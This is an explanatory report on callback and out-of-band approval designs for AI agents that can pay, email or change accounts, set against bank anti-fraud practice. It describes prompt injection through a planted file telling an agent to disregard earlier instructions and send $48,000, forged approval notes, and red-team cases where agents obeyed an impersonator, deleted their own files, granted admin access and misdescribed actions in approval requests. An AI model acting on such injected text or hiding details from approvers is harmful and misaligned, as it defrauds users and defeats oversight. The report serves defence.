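# Out-of-band verification and callback procedures for high-risk AI agent actions

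## How banks confirm payment instructions, and why agents need something similar

Out-of-band verification means confirming a request through a channel that the sender does not control and that differs from the one the request arrived on. Companies and banks rely on it to stop forged payment instructions. AI agents are AI models that act through tools such as email, a browser, a payment service or a command line. Out-of-band verification has become relevant to them because an outsider can present a false statement to an agent about as easily as to an accounts department.

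A payment clerk at a mid-sized company might receive an email that appears to come from a supplier the company has paid for years. It says that the supplier has changed banks and that Friday's invoice should be paid into a new account. The supplier may not have written the email, even if the address, tone and invoice number are all correct. Criminals break into real mailboxes and read the messages until a payment falls due. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Mandate fraud* (2022) describes this method for health service staff in Britain and warns that a matching address does not make a request legitimate. The FBI calls this kind of fraud business email compromise.

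### The callback, step by step

The standard defense is a callback: out-of-band verification in which the verifier contacts the supposed requester at an address or number already on record.

The clerk first puts the payment on hold. Checking afterwards does little good, because a wire transfer moves almost immediately and the sender can seldom reverse it, according to the Washington State Auditor's Office's *Best Practices for Sending Wire Transfers* (2022). Under the Wyoming State Auditor's Office's *Banking Verification Form* (2026), state agency staff should never process a change to bank details based on email alone.

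The clerk then takes the supplier's phone number from the company's own records, not from the message. J.P. Morgan explains to business customers that a criminal who controls the supplier's mailbox probably also controls any contact details in its emails, so a call to one of those numbers may reach the criminal, who will confirm the fake instructions. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Best Practices for ACH Electronic Payments* (2022), which covers the US network for batch bank transfers, adds that the number should be one that staff have used before. Wyoming's form has a field for the source of the number, which cannot be the person requesting the change.

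A callback can fail if an attacker has changed the contact details on file. *How to prevent ACH and bank fraud* (Washington State Auditor's Office, 2020) describes a case in which hackers with access to a vendor's mailbox asked a large government agency for a seemingly harmless update to the vendor's contact details. The agency checked by emailing the address it had on file, and the hackers, who were reading that mailbox, confirmed the change. They then asked for a change of bank account. The agency followed its protocol and called the number in its system, but that number now belonged to the hackers, so the call verified nothing. The office now recommends a second form of approval for any contact change that arrives by email, and a log of such changes for staff to consult before they change a bank account number.

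The clerk places the call and does not rely on an incoming one. J.P. Morgan warns that some fraudsters, knowing that companies call back, phone first and pose as the supplier so that the accounts department will count the conversation as its check. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) notes that criminals can use voice cloning to request a wire, so a familiar voice proves little. The clerk also needs to speak to the person responsible for the change. In one of J.P. Morgan's scenarios, the supplier's accounting department takes the call and emails the chief financial officer to check, but a criminal has taken over that email account and confirms the change.

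Once that person is on the line, the clerk asks them to state the new account details and compares the answer with the request. *What Are Call Back Procedures?*, a guide from Trustpair, a company that sells payment verification, notes that reading the details out and asking for a yes is a much weaker test because it invites agreement. J.P. Morgan's *Trust & Safety fraud education guide and checklist* likewise has the contact provide the account and routing details. A busy supplier who really did change something last month might say yes to a question about "the new account", but could not recite a fraudster's account number.

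The clerk then records the number called, where that number came from, who answered, what they said and how the call ended. Under the Washington guidance, a manager reviews this record before anyone enters the change. J.P. Morgan also tells companies not to rely on their own team's word that a callback happened, and gives the example of a junior employee who skipped it.

If the details match, the payment can go out. Dual authorization, which banks call dual control, requires two different people to approve an action before it takes effect. For a wire transfer, one employee initiates the payment and a second releases the funds.

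### Who bears the loss

In the United States, these procedures also determine who pays when something goes wrong. Much of the relevant law, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states enact, depends on the term "security procedure". The New York State Senate's *Section 4-A-201. Security Procedure* (2025), in the version in force since June 3, 2026, defines this as a procedure that a customer and its bank establish by agreement to verify that a payment order, or a message amending or cancelling it, is the customer's, or to detect errors in either. The definition lists callback procedures among the possible means, along with codes, identifying words, biometrics and encryption.

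It also lists measures that do not qualify by themselves. Comparing a signature with a specimen was already on the list, and the 2026 version adds requiring orders to come from a known email address, IP address or telephone number. That addition is the important part for the clerk, because it means a familiar sender is not enough to verify an order.

A bank that pays an unauthorized order from a business account bears the loss by default, as Benton (2015) explains in *Managing the Risk of Unauthorized Payments from Business Bank Accounts*. The New York State Senate's *Section 4-A-202. Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025) shifts the loss to the customer if the two had agreed on a security procedure, the procedure was a commercially reasonable protection against unauthorized orders, and the bank proves that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any recorded instructions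 from the customer. The order then counts as the customer's own, "whether or not authorized".

Commercial reasonableness is a question of law. A court considers the customer's stated wishes, the size, type and frequency of its usual orders, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers do. Benton points out that the procedure has to be reasonable for that customer and that bank, not the best available. A customer takes on the risk if it refuses a reasonable procedure, picks another, and agrees in a record to be bound by any order that passes the one it picked. A court applied this rule to a company that had declined dual control.

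This exception covers an impostor who sends the bank an order in the company's name. The case of the deceived clerk is worse for the company, because the clerk has the authority to send payments and the order is therefore the company's own. A security procedure that checks whether the order came from the company will correctly confirm that it did. J.P. Morgan tells customers that they are liable for all losses on payments that originate with an authorized user's credentials. The bank's summary goes further than the statute, but it describes the clerk's position well enough. The company needs its own check before the order reaches the bank. An agent that holds the company's payment credentials and has read a false message would seem to leave the company in the same position.

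Victims filed 24,768 complaints of business email compromise with the FBI in 2025 and reported losses of about $3.05 billion, up from $2.77 billion in 2024. The 2025 losses averaged roughly $123,000 per complaint, and only investment fraud cost more. Most of the money left by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026). The count includes only reported crimes. Cases in which the victim mentioned AI account for some $30 million, about one percent of the losses, although victims may not always know that AI was used. These totals do not measure how much of the fraud a callback would have prevented.

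### The agent in the clerk's place

An agent that handles invoices faces the same risks as a clerk doing that job. It reads messages that outsiders can send, opens files that other people can edit, and can move money. It will not call to confirm a payment instruction unless someone has built that step into the system around it.

Suppose a company has its agent pay the month's approved invoices from a shared folder, and an attacker can write to that folder. The attacker could leave a file telling the agent to disregard its earlier instructions and send $48,000 to a certain account. This is prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A subtler attacker could add an invoice with a new account number and a short note saying that the finance director approved the transfer on Tuesday. The note contains no command, but its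 claim would make the payment proper if it were true, so an agent that believes it will pay the invoice by following its legitimate instructions. The note is planted legitimizing context, which is false information left where an agent will find it in order to make a harmful action look authorized.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, treat forged commands and forged approvals as forms of prompt injection, since each gives the agent false information about who has authorized what. Their example is an email asking for a travel refund that "has been approved by the department head". A defense that cuts the agent off from all outside text would stop this fraud, but it would also make the agent ignore the department head's real approvals.

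Researchers tested whether existing filters notice claims of authority in emails. They used 4,200 pairs of professional emails that differed in a single clause. One email in each pair claimed some authority, such as a company framework that had pre-authorized the email assistant to reply, and the other was neutral. They ran two of Meta's injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on all the emails and measured how often each detector would rank a random authority-claiming email as more suspicious than a random neutral one. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59, where random guessing would score 0.5.

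That result is understandable because the detectors look for words typical of an attack, and these emails had none. A detector trained on claims of authority would presumably flag more of these emails, but it still would not distinguish true claims from false ones.

The models in the same experiment also did badly, even when the emails made no claim of authority. With a user prompt that allowed only reading and summarizing, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open-weight model well behind today's best, replied to 54.0% of the authority-claiming emails and 49.8% of the neutral ones, so the claim added only about four percentage points. A determined attacker can do far more than insert one clause. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used an automated attack that kept adjusting the context around a request, and it succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that fixed attacks had beaten in under 1% of attempts.

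### Why closer reading does not settle it

A more careful reader would catch some forgeries, because forgers make mistakes, such as giving a wrong job title or a date when the director was on leave. But a forged note can also match a real one word for word, and then even a careful reader can't tell them apart from the text.

Let *r(t)* be the probability that the agent refuses to pay after reading a note with text *t*, with everything else it knows held equal. The catch rate is the share of unauthorized actions that an approver refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of authorized actions that it refuses. Both rates equal *r(t)* for this note, because the forged and genuine copies have the same text. An agent that refuses nine in ten of the forged notes therefore also refuses nine in ten of the genuine ones. A more capable model can change this rate, but only for both kinds of note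 at once.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reach much the same conclusion with what they call an informal argument. An attacker can always make a claim that would make the action appropriate if it were true, and a defender who rejects all such claims will block the action even when the claim is true. This argument assumes the agent has no other evidence. An agent with months of correspondence may know, for example, that this director never approves transfers by leaving notes in folders. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian grant this, but add that an attacker who can shape the earlier history can corrupt that evidence too, much as the hackers in Washington changed the phone number before they asked for the money.

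The real note and the forgery have the same text, so telling them apart requires information from a source the attacker cannot write to. Someone can call the finance director on a number already on file and ask whether she approved the transfer.

### Three ways of asking a human

Many agent products already pause and ask someone for approval before a risky step. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey by Wang and colleagues in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while the agent was running. By the paper's own criterion, an approval is useful only if someone who has compromised the agent cannot produce it and if it commits to exactly the action that then takes place. Whether an approval meets that standard depends a good deal on how the system asks for it.

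The simplest way for an agent to confirm an action is to ask the user, in the agent's own chat, to reply "yes" to continue. The agent writes the question, and the answer comes back through a channel that the agent can read, write to or operate. Anyone else who can post in that channel can answer too. A clerk would make the same mistake by replying to a suspicious email to ask whether it was genuine. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a red-team study by Shapira and colleagues, two agents rightly distrusted an email, but then tried to check that the owner's account on the chat service Discord was genuine by messaging that same account, which might have been compromised.

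A system can instead send the question to the user's phone but let the agent word it. This is an improvement, because the user now taps "approve" on a device the agent cannot reach. However, the text on the screen is still the agent's description of what it is about to do. An agent misled by the planted note will repeat the falsehood, with a line such as "supplier invoice, approved by finance director". An agent under an attacker's control can describe a different payment altogether. Either way, the user is approving only a description, as when a bank clerk calls the right number but asks a leading question.

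The remaining method also uses another device, but it builds the message from the pending action. In the design that Kodathala and colleagues use as their reference, the agent submits its payment to a gateway, a separate computer that it cannot otherwise influence. The gateway takes the payee, account number and amount from the payment itself and displays them on the user's phone. The phone signs a digital fingerprint of that payment, and the gateway then carries out only the stored payment. Trusted rendering means building the approval screen from the action, using code that the agent cannot influence, and effect binding means tying the approval to that one action. Of the three methods, this is the closest to a proper callback, in which the clerk compares the actual account details rather than someone's description of them.

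This still doesn't settle whom to ask. A screen built from the fraudulent payment will correctly display the attacker's account number, and the employee who gave the agent its task may not know the supplier's real number. The note in the folder claimed the finance director's approval, and anyone else who receives the message may know no more about Tuesday's supposed decision than the agent did.

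## What makes a channel separate from the agent

Whether a channel is separate from an agent depends on what someone has connected to the agent, which may have access to the mailbox, calendar, office chat and text messages all at once. Separate channels are usually easier to identify for a human clerk, because a criminal who has broken into a supplier's mailbox seldom also controls the supplier's telephone.

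### The independence test

Kodathala and colleagues propose a test for whether a channel is separate from the agent. The tester first lists everything the agent can read, write or operate, including its working memory, its tools and their outputs, the machine it runs on, any password or key stored there, and its chat with the user. The tester then assumes that an attacker controls everything on the list and asks whether that attacker could obtain an approval the user never gave.

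An attacker can get past an approval check in four main ways. They can *read* an approval by seeing or reconstructing an answer the system would accept, such as a six-digit code in an inbox the agent monitors. They can *forge* one by working out an acceptable answer without the user, for instance from a code-generating secret stored in a file on the agent's machine. They can *answer* the request themselves if the reply travels through any channel the agent can reach. They can *replay* an approval by using one answer from the user to trigger two actions, or an action in another session. An approval is independent of the agent only if all four are impossible. Kodathala and colleagues add conditions about the approval screen and the exact action, which belong to trusted rendering and effect binding.

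Whether a channel is separate from the agent depends on where the credential is kept, not on what kind of credential it is. A passkey, for example, is a private key that a device holds and uses to sign a login or an approval. Security engineers generally rate passkeys above texted codes, but a passkey kept on the agent's own machine gives no independence from the agent.

Assuming that the attacker controls everything avoids having to guess how a deceived agent will behave. A planted note only deceives the agent, which might then never look for a confirmation code. But the agent might also open a confirmation link because it looks like the next step of its task, and nobody can reliably predict which it will do.

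The table applies the test to a personal agent that can use its owner's email and text messages but cannot operate the owner's phone. Kodathala and colleagues ran experiments on chat replies, authenticator codes and passkeys. The other rows follow from their definitions.

| Way of approving | Can the attacker read it? | Forge it? | Answer it? | Replay it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in the agent's chat | Yes | Yes, anyone can write "yes" | Yes | Yes |
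| Link in an email | Yes | No, if the link contains a long random value | Yes, by opening it | Only if the link works twice |
| Code in a text message | Yes | No, if the code is random and wrong guesses are limited | Yes, by typing it in | Only if the code works twice |
| Code from an authenticator app | If the user types it where the agent can see it | If the agent can read the secret behind the codes | Yes, once it has a code | Only if the code works twice |
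| Push notification with an "approve" button | No | No | If the same app is signed in on the agent's machine | If the approval does not name one request |
| Passkey on the user's phone | A visible signature is no use for another request | No | If the passkey also syncs to the agent's machine | No, each signature covers a fresh challenge |
| Call to a number on record | If recordings or transcripts reach the inbox | With a cloned voice, if the call reaches the attacker | If someone has forwarded the number | If the record of the call does not name the action |

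The texted code and the emailed link fail for the same reason, although many people consider the text safer. The authenticator code starts out on a device the agent cannot reach, but once the user types it into the agent's chat, the agent can enter it anywhere. Kodathala and colleagues modeled this relay in Tamarin, a program that searches security protocols for attacks, and it found one, as it did for the plain "yes".

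Asking a person for approval by phone does not help if the software that waits for the answer runs inside the agent. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software packages for building and running agents. One had no approval step. They judged that the agent could reach the approval step in the other nine, usually because that step runs in the agent's own process. This is a judgment about the packages' design, not a count of successful attacks. A developer can avoid the problem by moving the decision to another machine.

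### When the agent has the inbox

In September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, personal agents that show how far a consumer product can reach. Each dot has its own computer and the apps its user connects, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, and the user chooses what it may do on its own. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI's figure of "over 4,000 apps" and notes that people can message a dot in ChatGPT, Slack or Teams.

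Users can connect their email to ChatGPT. In August, OpenAI began letting paying users connect several Gmail accounts and search them in one conversation, according to Notebookcheck. In October, it added plugins for Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar (Voorhees, 2026, *OpenAI Adds iCloud Calendar and Mail Plugins and Dot Texting*). Dots have been available on the Plus plan worldwide since December 2, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

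Suppose a bank guards against fraud by emailing the customer a confirmation link whenever someone adds a new payee. The customer connects that inbox to an agent, which also has the bank's website open in its browser. A forged invoice leads the agent to add a criminal's account as a payee. The agent then opens the emailed link, and the bank records this as the customer's confirmation. The bank followed its usual procedure and has no way of knowing that the agent controls both channels. A customer who kept a separate email address for security messages would lose that protection by connecting both inboxes to the agent.

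*OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that users can text their dot over iMessage and RCS, the successor to SMS. The agent has access to that conversation, so a "yes" sent there is just another chat reply, even though the user typed it on a phone. Texting the dot does not by itself let it read texts from the user's bank. It can read those if the user connects an app that holds them or mirrors the phone's messages to a computer the agent operates.

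Fallback options can also weaken a good channel, because an attacker who can choose between two accepted methods only has to defeat the weaker one. When OpenAI checks a login with a push notification and the notification does not arrive, it tells the user to select "Try with email" and receive a one-time code in their inbox. This checks logins rather than a dot's actions, but any approval system with the same fallback would have the same weakness.

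OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts and rules that users can set. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot requests a refund only after the user approves. Whether such an approval is independent of the dot depends on where the user gives it and which program accepts it.

### What NIST requires of a second channel

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes the most detailed official rules for such channels. The current version is SP 800-63B-4 (NIST, July 2025). The rules cover people logging in to accounts, so they need some adaptation for approving an agent's actions.

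NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* defines an out-of-band authenticator as a physical device that the user controls and the service can address individually over an independent channel. Both channels may end on the same device, as long as it does not leak information between them without the user's participation. An agent that can open both the banking session and the text messages creates such a leak.

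NIST bars email for out-of-band authentication. It allows the telephone network, including text messages, but classes it as restricted. A service that uses the telephone network must offer users an alternative. Before sending a code, it should also check for warning signs such as a recent SIM change or the transfer of the number to another carrier. Codes must be random, have at least six digits, work only once and expire within ten minutes.

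NIST also no longer accepts a push notification that only asks the user to compare two numbers and tap "approve", because people tap without comparing. The user must transfer a secret from one channel to the other. NIST allows either direction, but when an agent runs the session, it is better for the session to display the code and the user to type it into the phone. The agent may know the code but cannot submit it from the phone, whereas typing a code from the phone into the session would give the agent a valid code. An agent could still display the code for a different request, so that the user approves that one instead.

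The ban on email does not cover recovery codes, because NIST does not count them as authentication. An agent with access to the inbox could therefore read the code that a service emails to someone who has lost their phone. How much this helps an attacker depends on what else the service requires before it restores the account.

### Asking the account in doubt

NIST's rules assume that the service chooses the channel. An agent that chooses its own channel for checking a claim may choose badly, as Shapira and colleagues found in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave agents email accounts, a shared Discord server and control of their own virtual machines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. The results are individual cases, so they do not show how often agents fail.

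The email that two of the agents distrusted came from a researcher who claimed to be their owner, Andy, and warned that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. When the agents turned to Discord for confirmation, Andy's account replied that he was still their creator, and both treated that as proof. Nobody had in fact taken over the account, so the agents reached the right conclusion. The check contributed nothing to it, though. An impostor would have sent the same reply, and evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is likelier under one than under the other:

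odds after the reply = odds before × P(reply | genuine owner) / P(reply | impostor)

When both probabilities are close to one, the odds barely change. The agents also treated their agreement with each other as reassuring, but both relied on the same Discord account, so their agreement was not an independent check.

The researcher then offered a photograph and answers to personal questions. One agent replied that accepting methods he controlled would let him define what counts as proof. This reasoning is sound, but it would also shut out a real owner who had lost his accounts. Shapira and colleagues point out that agents often have no trusted third party to ask outside the platforms in doubt. Whoever sets up the agent has to provide one in advance.

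In another case, a researcher changed his Discord display name to that of the agent's owner, Chris, and made requests that only an owner should make. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account still had the researcher's permanent ID, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where the agent accepted him as Chris, deleted its memory and configuration files at his request, and gave him administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions. This would stop someone using a false name, but not someone who had taken over the owner's real account.

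The remaining case involved no impersonation. A researcher who did not own the agent asked it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup. It asked for confirmation twice, but both times it asked the researcher and not the owner, so the confirmations provided no safeguard. The agent then wiped its local mail configuration, which the owner had to reinstall, while the email remained on the provider's server.

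### A printer in the attackers' reach

A payment confirmation that only looked separate failed at Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016. Thieves who had broken into the bank's network used its terminal for SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to send each other payment orders, to order transfers from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. A printer at the bank normally produced paper copies of SWIFT messages, which would have alerted the staff. BAE Systems, a British defense and security company, analyzed the malware that year and found code that suppressed those printouts and deleted records of the transfers. Staff assumed the printer had an ordinary fault, and $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines.

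The bank's printer produced a paper record, but its data came from computers that the thieves controlled. A daily summary that an agent writes about its own payments would have the same weakness. The bank's procedure also allowed payments to go ahead without anyone having seen a confirmation. An approval system should hold the action until an answer arrives, so that blocking the channel also blocks the payment.

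### Who enrolls the phone, and who can change the number

A separate channel still depends on a record of whose device is at the other end, so an attacker who can write to that record doesn't need to break into the channel.

An agent can register its own passkey for a user who has none yet, then use it to approve its own actions. Kodathala and colleagues call this enrollment squatting. The system accepts these approvals because their signatures are valid. Their formal proofs therefore assume that only the holder of the device can enroll the first passkey. When they removed that assumption, the Tamarin prover found the expected attack.

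The reference system requires a one-time token, delivered out of band, to register a user's first passkey. If the agent has access to the user's inbox, the usual welcome email with an activation link is not out of band. An administrator could instead hand over the token in person, or the user could enroll the phone before connecting any accounts to the agent.

Changing the contact record later carries the same risk. In the Washington State Auditor's Office's case, the hackers got the agency to call them with only an innocuous update to a vendor's contact details. An agent may not need to deceive anyone, because a browser signed in to the user's bank may have access to the page where customers edit their phone number. NIST treats setting or changing a registered number as enrolling a new authenticator, with the same controls. For agents, this suggests that a change of contact details needs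 at least as much protection as the payments it could enable, and that the confirmation should go to the old device.

Any system that confirms actions by phone needs a way to replace a lost phone, and the confirmation is only as secure as that procedure. Meeting an administrator in person is slow but outside any agent's reach. An emailed reset link is quicker, but the agent may be able to open it.

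### Voice cloning and the telephone

A telephone callback used to offer two protections, the number on record and a familiar voice. Software that clones a voice from a recording has largely removed the second. *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that listeners took a clone to be the same person as the original about 80% of the time, and correctly recognized a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. Listeners who know the speaker well might do better, but a payment clerk often has to judge the voice of someone they barely know. Video is not a safe alternative. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues.

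Voice cloning does the most damage when the criminal places the call. If the company hangs up and dials a number it already has, a cloned voice is useless unless the criminal can also receive that call, perhaps by moving the number to another SIM card or forwarding its calls. Callbacks still work, but they now depend almost entirely on the number being right, so the controls on changing it matter more than before.

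The two parties can also agree on codes. A single password is weak because anyone who overhears it can reuse it. NIST's rules for printed lists of secrets are a better model. They call for random codes that each work once and that the user receives securely, for example in person or by post. The list has to stay on paper or somewhere else the agent cannot search. If a photograph of it were in a cloud folder connected to the agent, the agent could read every code.

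A signed approval doesn't depend on recognizing the user. The user's phone signs the pending action with a key that never leaves the phone, so a recording of the user's voice doesn't help an attacker produce the signature. This method works only if someone has enrolled the right phone.

A person or system outside the agent's reach also has to place the call and record the answer. An agent with a telephone tool could dial the right number and report that the finance director agreed, but an attacker in control of the agent could invent that report.

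### Reaching the phone: CIBA

Software needs a standard way to ask a user a question on another device. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter et al., 2021) specifies one, known as CIBA. A client requests approval through an identity provider, which can identify the user and reach their phone. Its examples include a bank teller who needs to authenticate a customer at the counter. For an agent, the client should be a gateway on a separate machine from the agent's. For the $48,000 invoice, the exchange would go as follows.

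1. The gateway sends a request to the identity provider over an encrypted connection and proves its own identity. The request includes exactly one hint about who the user is, such as an email address or an account number. It may include a "binding message", a short text such as a random code for both devices to display, so that the user can see that the two belong together.
2. The provider checks the request and immediately returns a long random identifier for it, along with an expiry time. In the specification's example the request lasts 120 seconds.
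3. The provider contacts the user's phone, authenticates the user and asks for a decision. This exchange does not pass through the gateway or the agent.
4. The gateway collects the result in whichever way it registered for. It can ask the provider repeatedly, every five seconds by default, and hear that the request is still pending. Alternatively, the provider can notify the gateway that a result is ready, or send the result directly.
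5. If the user agreed, the gateway receives an ID token, which is the provider's signed statement of who authenticated, and an access token that permits further requests. The identifier from step 2 then stops working. If the user refused or the time ran out, the gateway gets an error and no tokens, and the invoice stays unpaid.

A successful exchange shows that the provider authenticated someone as the user and obtained consent, but not that the user saw the account number on the invoice. The client writes the binding message, which is optional and meant for matching two screens rather than describing a payment. The Rich Authorization Requests extension can add the details of an action. Kodathala and colleagues note that companies already use the combination for agents, but that the requesting system still supplies the details and the user does not sign them. The provider returns a bearer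 token, which works for whoever holds it. If the gateway passes a broad token to the agent, the agent can do anything the token covers.

CIBA also does not guarantee that the phone is out of the agent's reach. Fernandez and colleagues leave the means of authentication to the provider, so a provider could accept an emailed code, which an agent with access to the inbox could read. They offer an optional "user code", a secret that the user must supply before the provider will send anything to the phone, and they forbid clients to store it. This prevents strangers from sending unwanted requests. But the code stays the same from one request to the next, so a user who types it into the agent's chat once lets the agent start requests whenever it likes, though the agent still could not approve them.

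### Whether a second device stops more attacks

Kodathala and colleagues compared confirmation on the user's phone with confirmation in a window on the agent's machine and found that the phone version stopped no attacks that the window missed. Both versions used trusted rendering, but the phone version used a passkey and the window version had no signature.

The tests ran scripted attacks against five simulated approvers, ranging from a perfect checker to a careless one that sometimes approves without reading. The phone and the window gave the same result in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and approver. Their results also matched on 609 pairs of tasks and injected attacks from AgentDojo, a public test set for prompt injection. The three exceptions came from a button, found only in the phone version, that let the approver allow similar actions in future. For the careless approver, this button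 raised the success rate of one attack from 30% to 70%.

In every trial, the attacker controlled the agent but not the screen of the machine the agent ran on. A screen that nobody tampers with shows accurate information whether it is on that machine or on a separate device, so the experiments were almost certain to come out as they did. They provide little evidence about an attacker who takes over the whole machine, and protecting against that attacker is the main reason to use a phone.

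How much a phone adds depends on how well the agent is confined. If the agent can only call a few tools and the operating system draws the confirmation window outside its control, the window may be enough. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could run any command on their machines, some with administrator rights, and an agent with that access could tamper with a confirmation window. A phone also produces a signature that an auditor or a bank can verify later, which matters if the parties dispute who approved a payment. Kodathala and colleagues had no human participants, so it remains unknown whether people check a payment more carefully on a phone than in a window on the screen they are already using.

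## What the approver sees and what the approval covers

An attacker who cannot approve an action in the user's place may still get the user to approve one action while the system carries out another. To prevent this, the approval screen must describe the action accurately, and the approval must be valid only for that action. European law already requires payment providers to meet both conditions for online payments.

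### Dynamic linking in European payment law

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) sets technical rules for how banks and other payment providers check that a payment comes from the customer. The check produces an authentication code, which the provider may accept only once. For online payments, where the risk of fraud is higher, Article 5 also requires dynamic linking. The provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to that amount and payee, and any change to either must invalidate it. The provider must also protect the integrity of what the payer sees on screen throughout the process.

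A bare one-time code lacks this link. An authenticator app computes its six digits from a stored secret and the current time:

code = f(secret, time)

Nothing in the calculation refers to a payment. A customer who types in the code to approve $480 for a stationery supplier has produced six digits that would work equally well for $48,000 to a stranger, if an attacker can submit them first. A linked code includes the payment in the calculation, for example like this:

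code = f(secret, amount, payee, fresh random value)

The bank repeats the calculation for the payment it is about to make. If the amount or the payee has changed, the two codes do not match and the bank refuses the payment. The regulation allows any technology that meets its requirements, including one-time passwords and digital signatures.

When an agent pays a batch, such as a month's invoices, a special rule requires the code to be specific to the batch's total amount and its payees. On a plain reading of the rule, someone could change how the total is divided among those payees without invalidating the code.

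The details that matter in a payment are usually the amount and the payee. But an agent may also send emails, delete files or change settings, and the harmful detail may be an attachment or an extra recipient. An approval for these actions has to cover more than the law requires for payments.

### Valid signatures on the wrong transaction

On February 21, 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in what was then the largest theft of its kind. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the wallet required approval from at least three authorized signers. The signers reviewed what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the data they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. Five days later, Bybit reported that the thieves had compromised Safe, the company that supplied the wallet software, and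 that investigators had found no sign of a compromise in Bybit's own systems.

The signatures were valid and covered exactly the transaction that went through, so effect binding worked. However, the screen showed the signers false information about that transaction. Requiring several signers did not help because they all relied on the same compromised software to see what they were signing.

The signers also had hardware wallets, small devices that hold signing keys and can display some of what they sign. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. Rivas and colleagues think a careful review could have prevented the theft, but they note that the underlying data was not human-readable. Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of a similar form the month before, so a signer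 who noticed the unusual form might still have approved it.

Rivas and colleagues suggest that a simpler wallet, able to make only the transfers Bybit needed, might have prevented the theft because a device could have displayed each transaction in readable terms. Similarly, an agent's tool that can only pay a listed supplier is much easier to describe on a small screen than one that can run any command.

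### From a tool call to a signed approval

Kodathala and colleagues call their reference design ASU, for Agent Step-Up. An email sent by an agent would pass through it as follows.

1. The agent sends the gateway a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments, such as the recipient, subject and body of the email. It can add an explanation in its own words.
2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form called the effect descriptor. This records the tool, the type of effect, every argument, every recipient or other target, the user and session, and an expiry time. It leaves out the agent's explanation. The gateway rejects any argument that the tool's definition does not list.
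3. The gateway computes a digital fingerprint, or digest, of the descriptor and consults its policy, which may allow the action, refuse it or require approval. If the action needs approval, the gateway stores the descriptor and gives the agent only a reference number.
4. The user opens an approval page that the gateway sends directly to their phone. The page displays a card built from the descriptor.
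5. If the user approves, the phone checks that it is really the user, for example with a fingerprint, and its passkey signs a challenge containing the digest.
6. The gateway verifies the signature using the user's public key and keeps it as a receipt.
7. The agent returns with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the descriptor it stored in step 3. If the agent has also sent changed arguments, their digest does not match and nothing runs.

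The digest in step 3 has a short definition:

Δ = Canon(*q*)

*h* = SHA-256(JCS(Δ))

*q* is the tool call together with its context, such as the user and the session. Canon puts *q* into the standard form, the descriptor Δ. JCS, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, is a public standard for writing structured data as one exact sequence of characters, which the hash function SHA-256 turns into a 256-bit number, *h*. The same descriptor always gives the same *h*, and nobody knows a practical way to find two descriptors with the same *h*. A signature on *h* therefore commits the user to every detail of the descriptor, including details a payment code would leave out.

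Without the standard form, software could write the same action in several ways, such as with the arguments in a different order. Each version would have a different digest, so a valid approval might fail. Kodathala and colleagues found a small problem of this kind in a similar design from Microsoft. For three of five sample decimal numbers, a program in another programming language would compute a different digest. The mismatch would block a legitimate action but would not let a different one through.

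The phone does not sign *h* alone. It signs a challenge, *c*, that also identifies the request:

*c* = SHA-256(JCS({label, *h*, approval number, *n*, *g*}))

The label is a fixed text that marks the challenge as an ASU approval, and *n* is a random value used only once. *g* is empty unless the user has also agreed to similar future actions. Because of the approval number and *n*, two identical $80 payments need two approvals, and an attacker cannot reuse the signature from one for the other.

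In simulated trials, attackers who changed the action after approval or reused an old approval succeeded every time when the approval covered only the agent's session, but never against ASU. A one-time code also never stopped a changed action. These results follow almost directly from the designs, as Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge, but existing software often fails to tie the approval to the action. They could test this for eight approval mechanisms in the packages they audited. Three executed only what the approver had approved, one gave partial protection, and four let the action change after approval.

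### An emailed report with an extra recipient

Effect binding does not help if the user approves the wrong action. Kodathala and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to email report.txt to their boss with the subject "Weekly report". An attacker controls the agent, which prepares that email but adds a blind copy to another address.

If the agent writes the approval request, it can mislead the approver without saying anything false. For example, it can state that it is sending report.txt to the boss with the subject "Weekly report" but leave out that it is also blind-copying someone else. Even an approver who reads the request closely and compares it with the task will find nothing wrong.

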